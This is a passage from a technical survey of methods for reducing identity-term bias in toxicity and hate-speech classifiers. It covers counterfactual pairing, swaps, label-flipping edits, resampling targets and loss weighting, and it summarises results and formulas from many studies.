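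That leaves 56 newly missed comments without this explanation, still far more than the 20 newly caught. They were probably missed because pairing lowered the scores of comments with identity terms in general. An identity term on its own scored an average of 0.12 in the paired model, while the placeholder on its own scored 0.54 in the blind model. Some toxic comments that had been just above the threshold would then have fallen below it. A lower threshold might recover some of them while adding false positives elsewhere.

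Pairing only the non-toxic comments was meant to protect the asymmetric cases, but the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. With λ = 5, even the version trained on non-toxic pairs gave the identity terms nearly the same embeddings. Their average similarity was 0.81, compared with 0.25 in the untreated network, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. A network with such similar embeddings for "gay" and "straight" can't easily distinguish "That's so gay" from "That's so straight".

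Pairing also had mixed effects on how much error rates differed between groups. With the penalty weight λ set to 1, the share of harmless comments classified correctly varied less between identity terms, with the average difference falling from 0.084 to 0.039, but the difference for toxic comments rose from 0.082 to 0.104. With λ = 0.05, both differences shrank, to 0.058 and 0.078, and the counterfactual gap on harmless comments fell by half. A small penalty therefore looks like the better compromise when missed abuse matters.

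The same conflict occurs outside text. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) tested augmentation and pairing on image classifiers, using pictures edited to change an attribute such as sex. Models that treated the edited pairs alike did not always have similar error rates for the two groups.

### An opposite pattern in Dutch

Bauer and colleagues, whose gender results are in the previous section, also swapped terms for nationality, skin colour, sexuality, religion, age and ideology. They made about 6 to 19 copies of each post, using a list of 85 terms, and fine-tuned BERTje on the resulting data. They then put every term into 17 harmless and 17 toxic templates.

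On the harmless templates, swapping terms changed the untreated model's answer by 0.36 on average. All four ways of making copies reduced this to 0.011 or less. On the toxic templates, the average change rose from 0.11 to between 0.20 and 0.32. In the experiment by Garg and colleagues, augmentation had instead widened the gap on harmless templates and narrowed it on toxic ones.

The larger number of copies may explain why the Dutch model did so well on harmless sentences. The result on toxic sentences is harder to explain, but the two explanations given earlier for gender may apply, and wrong labels may also have contributed. More than half of the original posts were labeled "offensive" or "violent", and their copies kept the label. The researchers note that when a language model made substitutions freely, the new text sometimes no longer matched its label.

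Some of the copies were odd. When the language model had to choose from the list, it changed a Dutch idiom for blackening someone's name into one about making someone white, and it produced a sentence about coming out as old. When it could choose freely, it replaced a football club's colours with terms for levels of education.

The damage on toxic templates also varied by category. For religion, the change in the model's answer rose from 0.02 to at least 0.20, while for skin colour it fell from 0.31 to between 0.11 and 0.27. Skin colour had the most room to improve because it was the only category in which the untreated model's answers to toxic sentences already differed widely.

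### Terms missing from the list

The treatments did little to reduce the gap for the 12 terms that Garg and colleagues kept out of training, even when a treatment nearly eliminated the gap for listed terms. On harmless real comments, the gap for the 12 terms was 0.091 before treatment. Blindness barely changed it, augmentation lowered it to 0.087, and the strongest pairing lowered it to 0.076. Pairing only non-toxic comments raised it to 0.095.

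A longer list is the obvious remedy. In *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022) expanded a list automatically, starting from ten known pairs such as "man" and "woman". Their program works in three steps:

1. Find the ten words closest in meaning to each word of a known pair, using word embeddings.
2. Combine the two sets of ten into 100 candidate pairs.
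3. Find the 500 nearest neighbours of each word in a candidate pair, and keep the pair if the shared neighbours make up at least a quarter of all the distinct neighbours, or 200 words.

The last step removes words that appear in different contexts, but the output is still noisy. It includes sensible pairs such as "Muslim" and "Christian", but also "she" and "men", "homosexual" and "homosexuality", and "Africa" and "Zimbabwe".

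The researchers tested both lists on the Wikipedia comments with a convolutional network. They also included copies with placeholders in the augmented data, and they used both swapped and blinded copies for pairing.

| Treatment | Toxic comments correct | Non-toxic comments correct | AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 82.7% | 92.6% | 0.959 | 0.0084 |
| augmentation, ten pairs | 87.1% | 90.5% | 0.958 | 0.0086 |
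| augmentation, expanded list | 85.2% | 91.4% | 0.957 | 0.0045 |
| pairing, ten pairs | 75.3% | 94.7% | 0.953 | 0.0057 |
| pairing, expanded list | 73.3% | 94.6% | 0.949 | 0.0008 |

The expanded list reduced the gap much more, partly because the researchers also used it to make the test swaps. With the expanded list and pairing, the model missed 27% of toxic comments, up from 17%, although the researchers conclude that the methods do not harm overall accuracy or AUC. With augmentation, the model caught more toxic comments but also wrongly flagged more harmless ones, as we would expect if many copies had the wrong label.

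Transfer to new terms may be better in models with more prior knowledge of language. *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (Dorner, Peychev and colleagues, 2022) applied pairing with λ = 5 to RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, using Civil Comments. Swaps were made with the same 50 terms, with a much longer list, and with a program that removes the words marking one group and has a language model fill in words for another. The last three columns show how often the classifier classified both texts in a pair the same way.

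| Pairs used in training | Balanced accuracy | 50 terms | Longer list | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 88.4% | 78.4% | 81.3% | 76.7% |
| 50 terms | 87.0% | 98.3% | 89.1% | 86.3% |
| longer list | 87.2% | 93.1% | 98.2% | 90.5% |
| rewrites | 85.9% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 95.4% |

Training on the 50 terms removed more than 40% of the disagreements on the other two kinds of pair. That is much better than the result for the 12 held-out terms, but the test is weaker because the longer list may share words with the shorter one. Training on the rewrites transferred best but lowered balanced accuracy by 2.5 points.

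### Choosing which swaps to keep

A developer can try to separate the pairs that deserve the same answer from those that don't before training. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, used the language model GPT-2 to estimate how probable each sentence was. They kept a swap only if the new sentence was at least as probable as the original. For example, in a sentence telling Mexicans to go back to their countries, "Hispanics" is a plausible replacement but "women" is not.

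The method uses the language model's stereotypes to recognise stereotyped sentences, but it is a rough guide. When the researchers chose which of two swaps better preserved a sentence's hatefulness and plausibility, they agreed with the method 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

They fine-tuned BERT with λ = 0.2 on posts from Gab and Stormfront, two sites with many far-right users. They compared their filter with pairing only non-hateful posts, and with a version that replaced the identity term with a random word. The spread in the table is the standard deviation, in percentage points, of false positive rates across identity terms on harmless *New York Times* sentences.

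| Pairs used | Gab, F1 | Gab, spread | Stormfront, F1 | Stormfront, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 73.3 | 6.6 | 78.5 | 11.5 |
| non-hateful posts only | 70.0 | 7.7 | 77.6 | 5.0 |
| random words | 66.5 | 2.7 | 80.6 | 1.6 |
| probability filter | 73.3 | 2.4 | 82.0 | 2.0 |

The filter had the best F1 score on both collections, so it probably removes harmful pairs. But random words made the false positive rates about as even as the filter did. Much of the improvement in evenness must therefore come from making the model rely less on identity terms rather than from choosing the right groups to compare.

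Dorner and colleagues had nine crowd workers judge each of 720 pairs. For simple word swaps, the majority thought different treatment would be unfair in 97.5% of cases. This suggests that asymmetric pairs are rare, but the study covered only men and women, Christians and Muslims, and Black and white people. It left out gay and straight people, the groups in the best-known example. In a broader random sample of 500 pairs, which also included failed rewrites, the majority wanted equal treatment in 79%.

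Some of the disputed pairs were not obvious insults. For example, replacing "boys" with "Hindus" in a question about fishing trips made the question sound mocking to many readers, although neither word is abusive.

The researchers then trained a classifier on 5,490 judged pairs to filter the rest. It identified only 29% of the pairs that should not have to get the same answer. Filtering raised the share of human-approved pairs that got the same answer from 96.5% to 97.4%, a difference that could be due to chance, and left balanced accuracy at 85.9%. Filtering helped more when the researchers deliberately added 10,000 bad pairs, each made of a toxic comment and an unrelated harmless one. In that test, it raised balanced accuracy from 71% to 79%. A filter is therefore most useful when the program that makes the swaps is unreliable.

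### Pairing in newer language models

A model that writes text has no single toxicity score to compare. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* adapts the idea by checking whether responses to two prompts that differ only in demographic details have the same conclusions, recommendations and tone. These are hard to measure directly, so it instead uses scores from a reward model, which rates the quality of a response.

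Fine-tuning a model on paired texts doesn't always bring its ratings of the two versions closer. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) paired tweets in Standard American English with versions in African American English and trained language models to rate both alike on traits such as intelligence. The difference in ratings shrank for half of the traits but grew for several positive ones, including intelligence and determination. This is a harder test than swapping one identity term, because a change of dialect alters many parts of a sentence at once.

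### Edits that change the label on purpose

Swapping changes the group mentioned in a text but keeps the label. *Label-flipping edits* make a toxic text harmless, or the reverse, by changing as little of it as possible. For example, "women are terrible drivers" might become "women are excellent drivers". Researchers call the results counterfactually augmented data, a term easily confused with counterfactual augmentation.

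Such edits should help with unintended bias, because the word "women" appears in both versions and so can't explain why the labels differ. Sen, Samory and colleagues tested this in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022). They replaced some of the original training texts with edited versions that crowd workers and experts had written for earlier studies. The table shows BERT's results on real posts that contain identity terms and on HateCheck.

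| Task and test set | Training data | F1 | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, real posts | originals | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| | with edits | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Hate speech, real posts | originals | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| | with edits | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | originals | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| | with edits | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | originals | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
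| | with edits | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The F1 score rose every time, but the false positive rate also rose in three of the four comparisons, and in all four with logistic regression, a simpler model. On the real posts about sexism, the edits reduced total errors from about 920 to 780 but increased the number of harmless posts wrongly flagged from about 170 to 390. The paper doesn't report AUCs, so part of the increase in false positives may come from a general shift towards higher scores.

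The type of edit is a better explanation. Someone can also make "women are terrible drivers" non-sexist by writing "some people are terrible drivers". The two versions then differ only in the gendered word, so the model learns to treat that word as a sign of sexism. Sen and colleagues found that models trained only on edits to identity words generally had the highest false positive rates. On HateCheck, training on a mixture of edits reduced false positives for hate speech without lowering the F1 score.

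This may also explain the exception, BERT for hate speech on HateCheck. In that training data, 55% of the edits to hateful and harmless texts changed words that express feeling. The model trained on the edited texts correctly classified "I absolutely adore Muslims", which the model trained on the originals misclassified. The edits that help reduce bias against identity terms are therefore those that leave the identity term in place.

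Writing the edits by hand is expensive. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) used three language models to write them instead, then trained RoBERTa on the results. Human edits worked best overall on test sets from other sources, and ChatGPT's came close. Edits from two smaller systems, Flan-T5 and Polyjuice, were much less useful because they often failed to change the label. Polyjuice, for instance, turned a complaint about "female engineering teachers" into one about "female managers teachers", which is just as sexist, so training on it as a harmless example teaches the classifier to miss sexism.

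Newer systems still have to balance changing the label reliably with keeping edits small. *iFlip* (2026) has a language model revise its edits repeatedly in response to feedback. It changes the label more reliably than earlier methods but makes more changes to the text. Its tests used film reviews and news articles, so they don't show whether such edits would reduce false positives on identity terms.

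## Resampling so that groups and labels are evenly combined

Resampling uses only the texts a developer already has, whereas supplementation, swapping and label-flipping edits add new sentences to the training data. *Downsampling* discards some over-represented texts at random, and *oversampling* repeats some under-represented ones.

Of the 868 Wikipedia comments containing "gay", about 498 are toxic and 370 are not. To bring the toxic share down to the collection's average of 9.6%, a developer could keep all the harmless comments and only 39 of the toxic ones, discarding the other 92%. Alternatively, the developer could keep everything and use each harmless comment about 13 times, but this gives the model no new harmless uses of the word to learn from.

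### Four targets

A developer also has to decide what counts as balanced. Suppose a collection has 1,000 examples from two groups, and one of its two labels is *favoured*, meaning it brings an advantage such as a job offer.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured label | 80 | 20 |
| Other label | 420 | 480 |

The favoured label applies to 16% of group A and 4% of group B, so a model can lower its loss by treating membership of A as a sign of the favoured label. Han and colleagues compare four targets for correcting this:

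- *Equal groups*: A and B have the same number of examples.
- *Equal groups within each label*: A and B have the same number of favoured examples and the same number of other examples.
- *Equal cells*: all four combinations of group and label have the same number of examples.
- *Equal opportunity*: A and B have the same number of favoured examples, and the other label stays as it was.

Han and colleagues proposed the equal opportunity target themselves and named it after the fairness criterion.

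| Target | Examples after downsampling | Favoured share in A and B | Examples after oversampling | Uses of each favoured B example when oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 1,000 | 16% and 4% | 1,000 | 1 |
| Equal groups within each label | 880 | 4.5% and 4.5% | 1,120 | 4 |
| Equal cells | 80 | 50% and 50% | 1,920 | 24 |
| Equal opportunity | 940 | 4.5% and 4.0% | 1,060 | 4 |

Equalising the group totals changes nothing here, because each group already has 500 examples. Making the four combinations of group and label equal in size leaves only 80 of the 1,000 examples, because the smallest has 20 and the other three must be cut to match.

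Weights can reach the same targets without adding or discarding anything. For equal opportunity, a favoured example from group *g* gets the weight

*n*(favoured) / (2 × *n*(favoured, *g*))

where *n* counts examples. The weight is 100/160 = 0.625 for group A and 100/40 = 2.5 for group B. The favoured examples of each group then have a total weight of 50, and all other examples keep a weight of 1. For equal cells, each example gets 1,000 divided by four times the size of its cell, which is 12.5 for the 20 favoured examples from B and 0.52 for the 480 others from B. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026), a paper on predicting heart failure, shows that oversampling and weighting to equal groups have the same average loss. They can still lead to different models, because training works through the data in small random batches.

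In this example, downsampling to make the groups equal within each label also lowers the favoured label's share of the data from 10% to 4.5%, so the model would assign that label less often to everyone. To keep the share at 10%, the developer would have to cut the other label to 180 examples per group, leaving 400 examples in total instead of 880. The weights for this target keep the share at 10% automatically.

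### The targets applied to toxic comments

"Non-toxic" is the favoured label for a comment's author because a website is more likely to publish a comment with that label. The true positive rate for "non-toxic" is 1 − FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate for "toxic", so the equal opportunity target addresses false positives.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of Civil Comments split into two groups by whether a comment mentions any of eight identities. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows what downsampling to each target would do.

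| Target | Comments left | Toxic share, identity mentioned | Toxic share, none mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 269,038 | 16.4% | 7.9% |
| Equal groups | 216,242 | 16.4% | 7.9% |
| Equal groups within each label | 206,136 | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| Equal cells | 50,924 | 50% | 50% |
| Equal opportunity | 211,189 | 16.4% | 12.4% |

Equalising the groups alone discards a fifth of the comments and does not change the link between identity and toxicity. Equalising them within each label removes the link and discards nearly the same number of comments. The equal opportunity target discards only harmless comments that mention no identity, and it halves the difference in toxic shares. The rest remains because more of the toxic comments mention an identity, and this target discards no toxic comments.

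Making every combination of group and label the same size also raises the overall share of toxic comments from 11% to 50%, so a model trained on the resampled data will give most comments higher scores. A website that kept its old threshold would then flag more comments about every group. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* cites the same effect in medicine, where oversampling a rare outcome makes models overestimate its risk.

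Idrissi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on these comments and measured worst-group accuracy. It was 61.3% without rebalancing, 71.8% after downsampling to make every combination of group and label the same size, and 72.0% after oversampling to do the same. They also tried balancing only the labels, which doesn't require knowing which comments mention an identity. Oversampling toxic comments raised worst-group accuracy to 67.5%, but downsampling harmless ones lowered it to 51.2%.

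When only the labels are balanced, about 61% of the comments in this collection that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 40% of the others, so a mention alone now makes "toxic" the better guess. The drop from downsampling more likely comes from losing seven in eight harmless comments than from this imbalance, since oversampling produces the same shares and helped. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that downsampling by label can leave too few examples from small groups.

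### Balancing men and women within occupations

Han and colleagues compared the targets on a task where a model had to predict a person's occupation, out of 28, from a short online biography. They used a fixed BERT model to turn each biography into numbers and trained a small network on those numbers. The gap in the table is the difference in TPR between men and women, in percentage points, combined across occupations.

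| Target | Method | Training examples | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 257,000 | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Equal groups | downsampling | 237,000 | 82.1% | 15.9 |
| Equal groups | weights | 257,000 | 82.3% | 15.6 |
| Equal cells | downsampling | 5,000 | 66.1% | 10.9 |
| Equal cells | weights | 257,000 | 74.7% | 7.4 |
| Equal opportunity | downsampling | 37,000 | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| Equal opportunity | weights | 257,000 | 75.7% | 13.9 |

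Each of the 28 occupations counts as a favoured label in turn, so the equal opportunity target here is the same as equal groups within each label. Equalising the totals for men and women had almost no effect because they were already close to equal. Equalising the cells left only about 90 biographies for each of the 56 combinations of gender and occupation. Weighting kept all the data and reduced the gap further at this target, but it made a mistake on a biography from a rare occupation count far more than a mistake on a professor's, and accuracy fell by 7.6 points.

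Downsampling to equal opportunity had the best compromise by the DTO measure, but it might have lost less accuracy if Han and colleagues had kept more data. In *Balancing the Scales*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2024) count only 289 men among 3,978 dietitians. Keeping those men and an equal number of women leaves 14.5% of dietitians. Keeping every occupation's share of the data fixed as well means cutting each occupation to 14.5%, which leaves about 37,000 of the 257,000 biographies. Judging from these numbers, Han and colleagues probably did this. Matching men and women within each occupation, without fixing the occupations' shares, would have left about 190,000.

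### Does weighting or downsampling work better?

Han and colleagues found that downsampling beat weighting on both accuracy and the gap when the target was equal opportunity. Eshuijs and colleagues found the opposite with what should be the same weights. Their untreated model had an accuracy of 81.0% and a gap of 16.4. Downsampling gave 79.2% and 8.4, while weighting gave 80.1% and 7.1. They note the discrepancy but don't explain it. The two teams turned the biographies into numbers differently and tuned their models by different rules.

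Eshuijs and colleagues tried two other ways of setting the weights that keep the same ratio between genders. Their data has 17,236 female and 1,735 male nurses, so the equal opportunity weights are about 0.55 for women and 5.5 for men. One alternative keeps the women's weight at 1 and raises the men's to 9.9, which makes nurses count more overall. The other lowers the women's weight to 0.10 and keeps the men's at 1, so nurses count less. Raising the smaller gender's weight in every occupation gave an accuracy of 79.8% and a gap of 6.9, while lowering the larger gender's gave 79.3% and 7.9. The ratio between the groups apparently matters more than the overall level.

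Two more reruns add to the uncertainty about accuracy. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, downsampled to equal groups within each occupation, which lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 78.5% and the gap from 16.7 to 9.2 points. Shen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *fairlib*, a software package for comparing fairness methods, tuned their models more thoroughly than earlier work had. They report that resampling to the equal opportunity target raised accuracy from 82.25% to 83.83% and lowered the gap from 14.9 to 9.5 points. The gap after resampling was between 8 and 10 points in all four studies, so the gain in fairness is well supported. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of almost 4 points to a gain of 1.6, so it must depend heavily on how the developer trains the model.

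### Why balancing made the tweet classifier more accurate

Han and colleagues also trained a model to classify tweets as happy or sad. The labels came from emoji that earlier researchers had removed from the text, and the tweets were grouped by whether they were in African American English or Standard American English. Weighting the tweets so that every combination of group and label counted equally raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.0% and reduced the gap between groups from 31.0 to 21.5. Downsampling, which left 40,000 of the 100,000 training tweets, gave an accuracy of 71.9% and a gap of 23.2.

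Other teams found larger improvements on the same data. Shen, Han and colleagues raised accuracy from 72.1% to 76.2% with either method and cut the gap from 40.2 to about 15. Eshuijs and colleagues raised accuracy from 72.3% to about 75.5% and cut the gap from 38.1 to 10.4 with downsampling and 11.4 with weights.

Balancing helped accuracy here because of how researchers had built the test set. They had skewed the training tweets on purpose:

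| | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 40% | 10% |
| Sad | 10% | 40% |

Each of the four cells makes up 25% of the test set. A model that labels every tweet in African American English happy and every other tweet sad is right 80% of the time on the training data and 50% on the test data. Balancing the training data reduces the model's reliance on this shortcut, so it makes fewer mistakes on the test set.

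The biographies, by contrast, were split at random into training and test sets. About 91% of the nurses are women in both sets, so using gender as a clue helps a model on the test, and removing that clue lowers its accuracy. Downsampling also removed 86% of the biographies but only 60% of the tweets. Most toxicity collections resemble the biographies in that their test comments have the same skew as their training comments, so a small drop in test accuracy does not prove that the balanced model is worse at judging comments.

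### Overfitting to repeated texts

Oversampling repeats a few texts many times during training, so the model may memorise them instead of learning what they have in common. In the Civil Comments data used by Idrissi and colleagues, the smallest cell has 12,731 toxic comments that mention no identity, and the largest has 148,186 harmless ones. Suppose a program draws from the four cells equally often, and one pass has as many draws as there are comments. On average, each pass will use a comment in the smallest cell 5.3 times and one in the largest 0.45 times. Over 20 passes, that comes to about 106 and 9 times.

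Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) trained BERT this way for 20 passes in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Worst-group accuracy on Civil Comments fell sharply during training with both oversampling and weighting, but not with downsampling. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) had found the same drop when balancing only the labels, and attributed it to overfitting on the smallest group within the rarer label, whose examples the program samples or weights most heavily.

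Idrissi and colleagues avoided the collapse by stopping training early. Their best oversampled model for Civil Comments trained for about three passes through the data. Without early stopping and strong regularisation (penalties that discourage memorising), worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for oversampling but only 1.5 for downsampling, averaged over two text and two image collections. They recommend trying downsampling first, partly because one pass took about 5 minutes, compared with 33 for oversampling.

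A developer needs a separate set of texts with group labels to decide when to stop training. When Idrissi and colleagues chose their models by average accuracy instead of using such labels, worst-group accuracy was about 10 points lower for downsampling and 17 points lower for oversampling. Group labels on a small validation set can therefore matter more than those on the whole training set.

To balance the data while still using all of it, Hill and colleagues trained BERT on the full collection, then replaced its last layer with one trained on a small, separate set. For Civil Comments, they used half of the validation set, which is enough for about 4,200 comments split equally among the combinations of group and label. Retraining the layer helped only when the small set was better balanced than the original training data. On Civil Comments, it gave results close to those from training the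 whole network at the same balance. The method requires group labels only for the small set.

### Small groups and combinations of groups

Every balancing target is harder to reach when a group has few examples. In the full Civil Comments collection, about 290 toxic comments refer to heterosexual people and about 3,120 refer to gay people. Downsampling to equalize these counts would discard 91% of the toxic comments about gay people. Oversampling would use each of the 290 comments about heterosexual people nearly 11 times. If a group has only a handful of comments, repeating them mostly teaches the model those particular comments, and a developer would do better to collect or write new ones.

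Another reason not to discard texts about large groups is that they can help a detector judge texts about other groups. In *PersonaHate*, small detectors trained on texts about a single group had an average F1 score of 55.6%. One trained on texts about all groups averaged 79.9% and did better for each of the 12 groups tested. The full set was also larger, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Still, the texts about other groups clearly helped, and downsampling to the size of the smallest group would remove many of them.

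Combinations of groups multiply the number of cells. Han and colleagues suggest treating each combination as its own group, so that *k* attributes with two values each make 2ᵏ groups. Three such attributes and 28 occupations would make 224 cells, and some would almost certainly be empty. Balancing one attribute at a time needs less data, but the share of toxic comments could then be right among comments about men and about women and still be wrong among those about Muslim women.

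In toxicity data, one comment can also mention several groups. Repeating a harmless comment about gay Muslims changes the balance for both "gay" and "Muslim", so a developer can't simply correct one term after another. Merging all identities into one group, as Idrissi and colleagues did, avoids this problem but hides differences between the identities. In the full collection, 28% of comments about gay people and 14% of comments about women are toxic, and balancing the merged group doesn't make those two shares equal.

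### The settings a developer has to choose

| Setting | Typical choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Equal groups within each label, or equal cells | Equal cells can discard most of the data or repeat a few texts many times |
| Sampling ratio | 1:1 between groups | Exact balance may not give the smallest gap |
| Group definition | Identity mentioned, or the author's dialect or gender | Broad groups hide differences, and narrow ones have too few texts |

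The sampling ratio doesn't have to be 1:1. Han and colleagues also slightly reversed the original skew in the tweets, so that 40% of the happy tweets were in African American English. The gap fell from 21.5 to 11.3 with weighting and from 23.2 to 11.8 with downsampling, and accuracy barely changed. The network that turned the tweets into numbers was trained on 1.2 billion other tweets and stayed fixed, so it may already have linked dialect with mood in a way balanced data could not undo. Han and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and they picked the ratio by its test results, which makes the improvement look larger than it would on new data.

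*Fair for a few* (2025) searches a grid of ratios for the best combination of fairness and accuracy, but rules out any ratio that would reverse which group has more favoured labels. That rule would have excluded the best setting for the tweets. The best ratio can also fall short of 1:1. Hill and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell as they brought MultiNLI closer to exact balance. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from or contradicts the other.

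FairBatch also adjusts the ratio, but does so during training. It measures the gap as the model learns and samples more often from the groups on which the model does worse. When Shen, Han and colleagues tested it on the biographies, the gap was 10.8 and accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, to 81.8%, compared with a drop of 3.7 points for downsampling. FairBatch also did much better than downsampling on rare occupations, which raised the F1 score averaged equally over all occupations to 75.1, compared with 67.7 for downsampling.

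Balancing one kind of group may not fix another kind of bias. Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, grouped tweets by dialect, as estimated by an automatic classifier. With equal numbers of tweets in each dialect, their model wrongly labeled 8.9% of tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of tweets in the other dialect. When they also gave both dialects the same mix of labels, these rates rose to 10.7% and 4.9%, and overall accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.7%. Annotators may have mislabeled harmless tweets in African American English as abusive, and resampling does not correct those labels.

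## Weighting examples in the loss

Instance weighting multiplies each training comment's loss by a number. A weight of 2 makes an error on that comment count twice as much. Weights based on the size of each combination of group and label, like those in the previous section, are easy to calculate for two groups. They are harder to calculate for the Wikipedia comments, which involve about 50 identity terms, many of them rare, and can contain several terms each. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues derived weights for this case and compared them with swapping and supplementation.

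### A distorted sample of an unbiased world

The derivation starts from an imaginary world in which toxicity does not depend on identity terms, so comments with "gay" are toxic as often as comments with "straight". It treats a real dataset as a biased sample from that world, because toxic comments with "gay" were more likely to be included than harmless ones. When young people rarely answer the phone, pollsters give each young respondent more weight to correct a similar bias.

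Let *x* be a text, *y* its label and *z* the identity information in it, and let *s* = 1 mean that the text got into the collection. *Q* stands for probabilities in the imaginary world and *P* for probabilities in the collection. Zhang and colleagues make four assumptions:

1. The collection consists of the selected texts: *P*(·) = *Q*(· | *s* = 1).
2. In the imaginary world, identity does not predict the label: *Q*(*y* | *z*) = *Q*(*y*).
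3. A text's chance of selection depends only on its label and identity terms, and is never zero: *Q*(*s* = 1 | *x*, *y*, *z*) = *Q*(*s* = 1 | *y*, *z*) > 0.
4. Selection does not change how often each group comes up: *P*(*z*) = *Q*(*z*).

The weight for each text is then

*w* = *Q*(*y*) / *P*(*y* | *z*)

To see why, start with the denominator. The collection contains only selected texts, so *P*(*y* | *z*) equals *Q*(*y* | *z*, *s* = 1). By Bayes' theorem, this is

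*Q*(*s* = 1 | *y*, *z*) × *Q*(*y* | *z*) / *Q*(*s* = 1 | *z*)

Identity does not predict the label in the imaginary world, so *Q*(*y* | *z*) is just *Q*(*y*). Selection leaves the frequency of each group alone, so *Q*(*s* = 1 | *z*) is just *Q*(*s* = 1). Putting both into the formula for the weight gives

*w* = *Q*(*s* = 1) / *Q*(*s* = 1 | *y*, *z*)

This is the average chance of selection divided by the chance for texts with this label and identity. The rest of the text has no effect on selection, so *x* can go into the last condition as well, and a second use of Bayes' theorem gives

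*w* = *Q*(*x*, *y*, *z*) / *P*(*x*, *y*, *z*)

A text's weight, *w*, is *Q* / *P*, where *Q* is how common the text is in the imaginary world and *P* is how common it is in the collection. In the average weighted loss, each text's loss is multiplied by *P* × *w*, which equals *Q*. So on average, training on the weighted collection minimises the same loss as training on an undistorted sample.

### The same weights in earlier fairness research

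Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, had already used these weights for decisions such as hiring. They take the probability that a combination of group and label would have if the two were unrelated, and divide it by the probability it actually has:

*w* = *P*(*y*) *P*(*z*) / *P*(*y*, *z*)

Since *P*(*y*, *z*) is *P*(*y* | *z*) × *P*(*z*), the *P*(*z*) cancels and leaves *P*(*y*) / *P*(*y* | *z*). This is the weight Zhang and colleagues used, because they set *Q*(*y*) to *P*(*y*).

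In Kamiran and Calders's example, an employer accepts four of five men and two of five women. If sex and outcome were unrelated, accepted women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the applicants, but they make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 30/20 = 1.5. The other weights are 0.67 for rejected women, 0.75 for accepted men and 2 for the rejected man. With these weights, each sex counts as three accepted people and two rejected people.

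Kamiran and Calders considered only a single two-valued attribute, for which a developer can calculate every weight by counting. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) points out that *k* two-valued attributes and a two-valued label require 2ᵏ⁺¹ weights. Three attributes need 16. Fifty identity terms, each present or absent, would need about two quadrillion, and almost none of those combinations occur in 159,686 comments. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate *P*(*y* | *z*) with a model.

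### The weights for "gay"

In the Wikipedia collection, 9.6% of all comments are toxic, as are 57.4% of comments containing "gay". A non-toxic comment containing the word therefore gets a weight of 0.904/0.426, or about 2.12, and a toxic one gets 0.096/0.574, or about 0.17. The table gives the weights for the five terms counted earlier, calculated as if each term were the only information in *z*.

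| Term | Toxic share | Weight if non-toxic | Weight if toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 57.4% | 2.12 | 0.17 |
| homosexual | 34.4% | 1.38 | 0.28 |
| Mexican | 21.6% | 1.15 | 0.44 |
| blind | 14.8% | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| black | 13.1% | 1.04 | 0.73 |

With the weights applied, the roughly 370 harmless comments containing "gay" count as 785, and the 498 toxic ones count as 83. The total is still 868, so the weighted toxic share is 83/868, or 9.6%.

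Supplementation reaches the same share by adding about 4,320 harmless texts and leaving the weight of the 498 toxic comments unchanged. Weighting works mostly by reducing the weight of each toxic comment to a sixth of what it was. It gives the model no new examples of harmless uses of "gay", and the model also learns less from insults containing the word.

### Does selection depend only on the label and the identity term?

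The proof requires that all texts with the same label and identity terms were equally likely to enter the collection. In a footnote, Zhang and colleagues say that they ignore selection by topic and domain. This is a large omission for toxicity data, since many dataset creators searched for particular keywords and topics. In their survey, Garg and colleagues also cite experiments in which the source of the texts affected the quality of a dataset more than the sampling strategy did.

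The sexist tweets that Zhang and colleagues used are an example. Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020) report in *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* that the people who collected the tweets noticed that hateful tweets often included the hashtag of an Australian cooking show, *My Kitchen Rules*, because its female contestants attracted sexist remarks. Sexist tweets about the contestants were therefore more likely to end up in the data than sexist tweets about other people.

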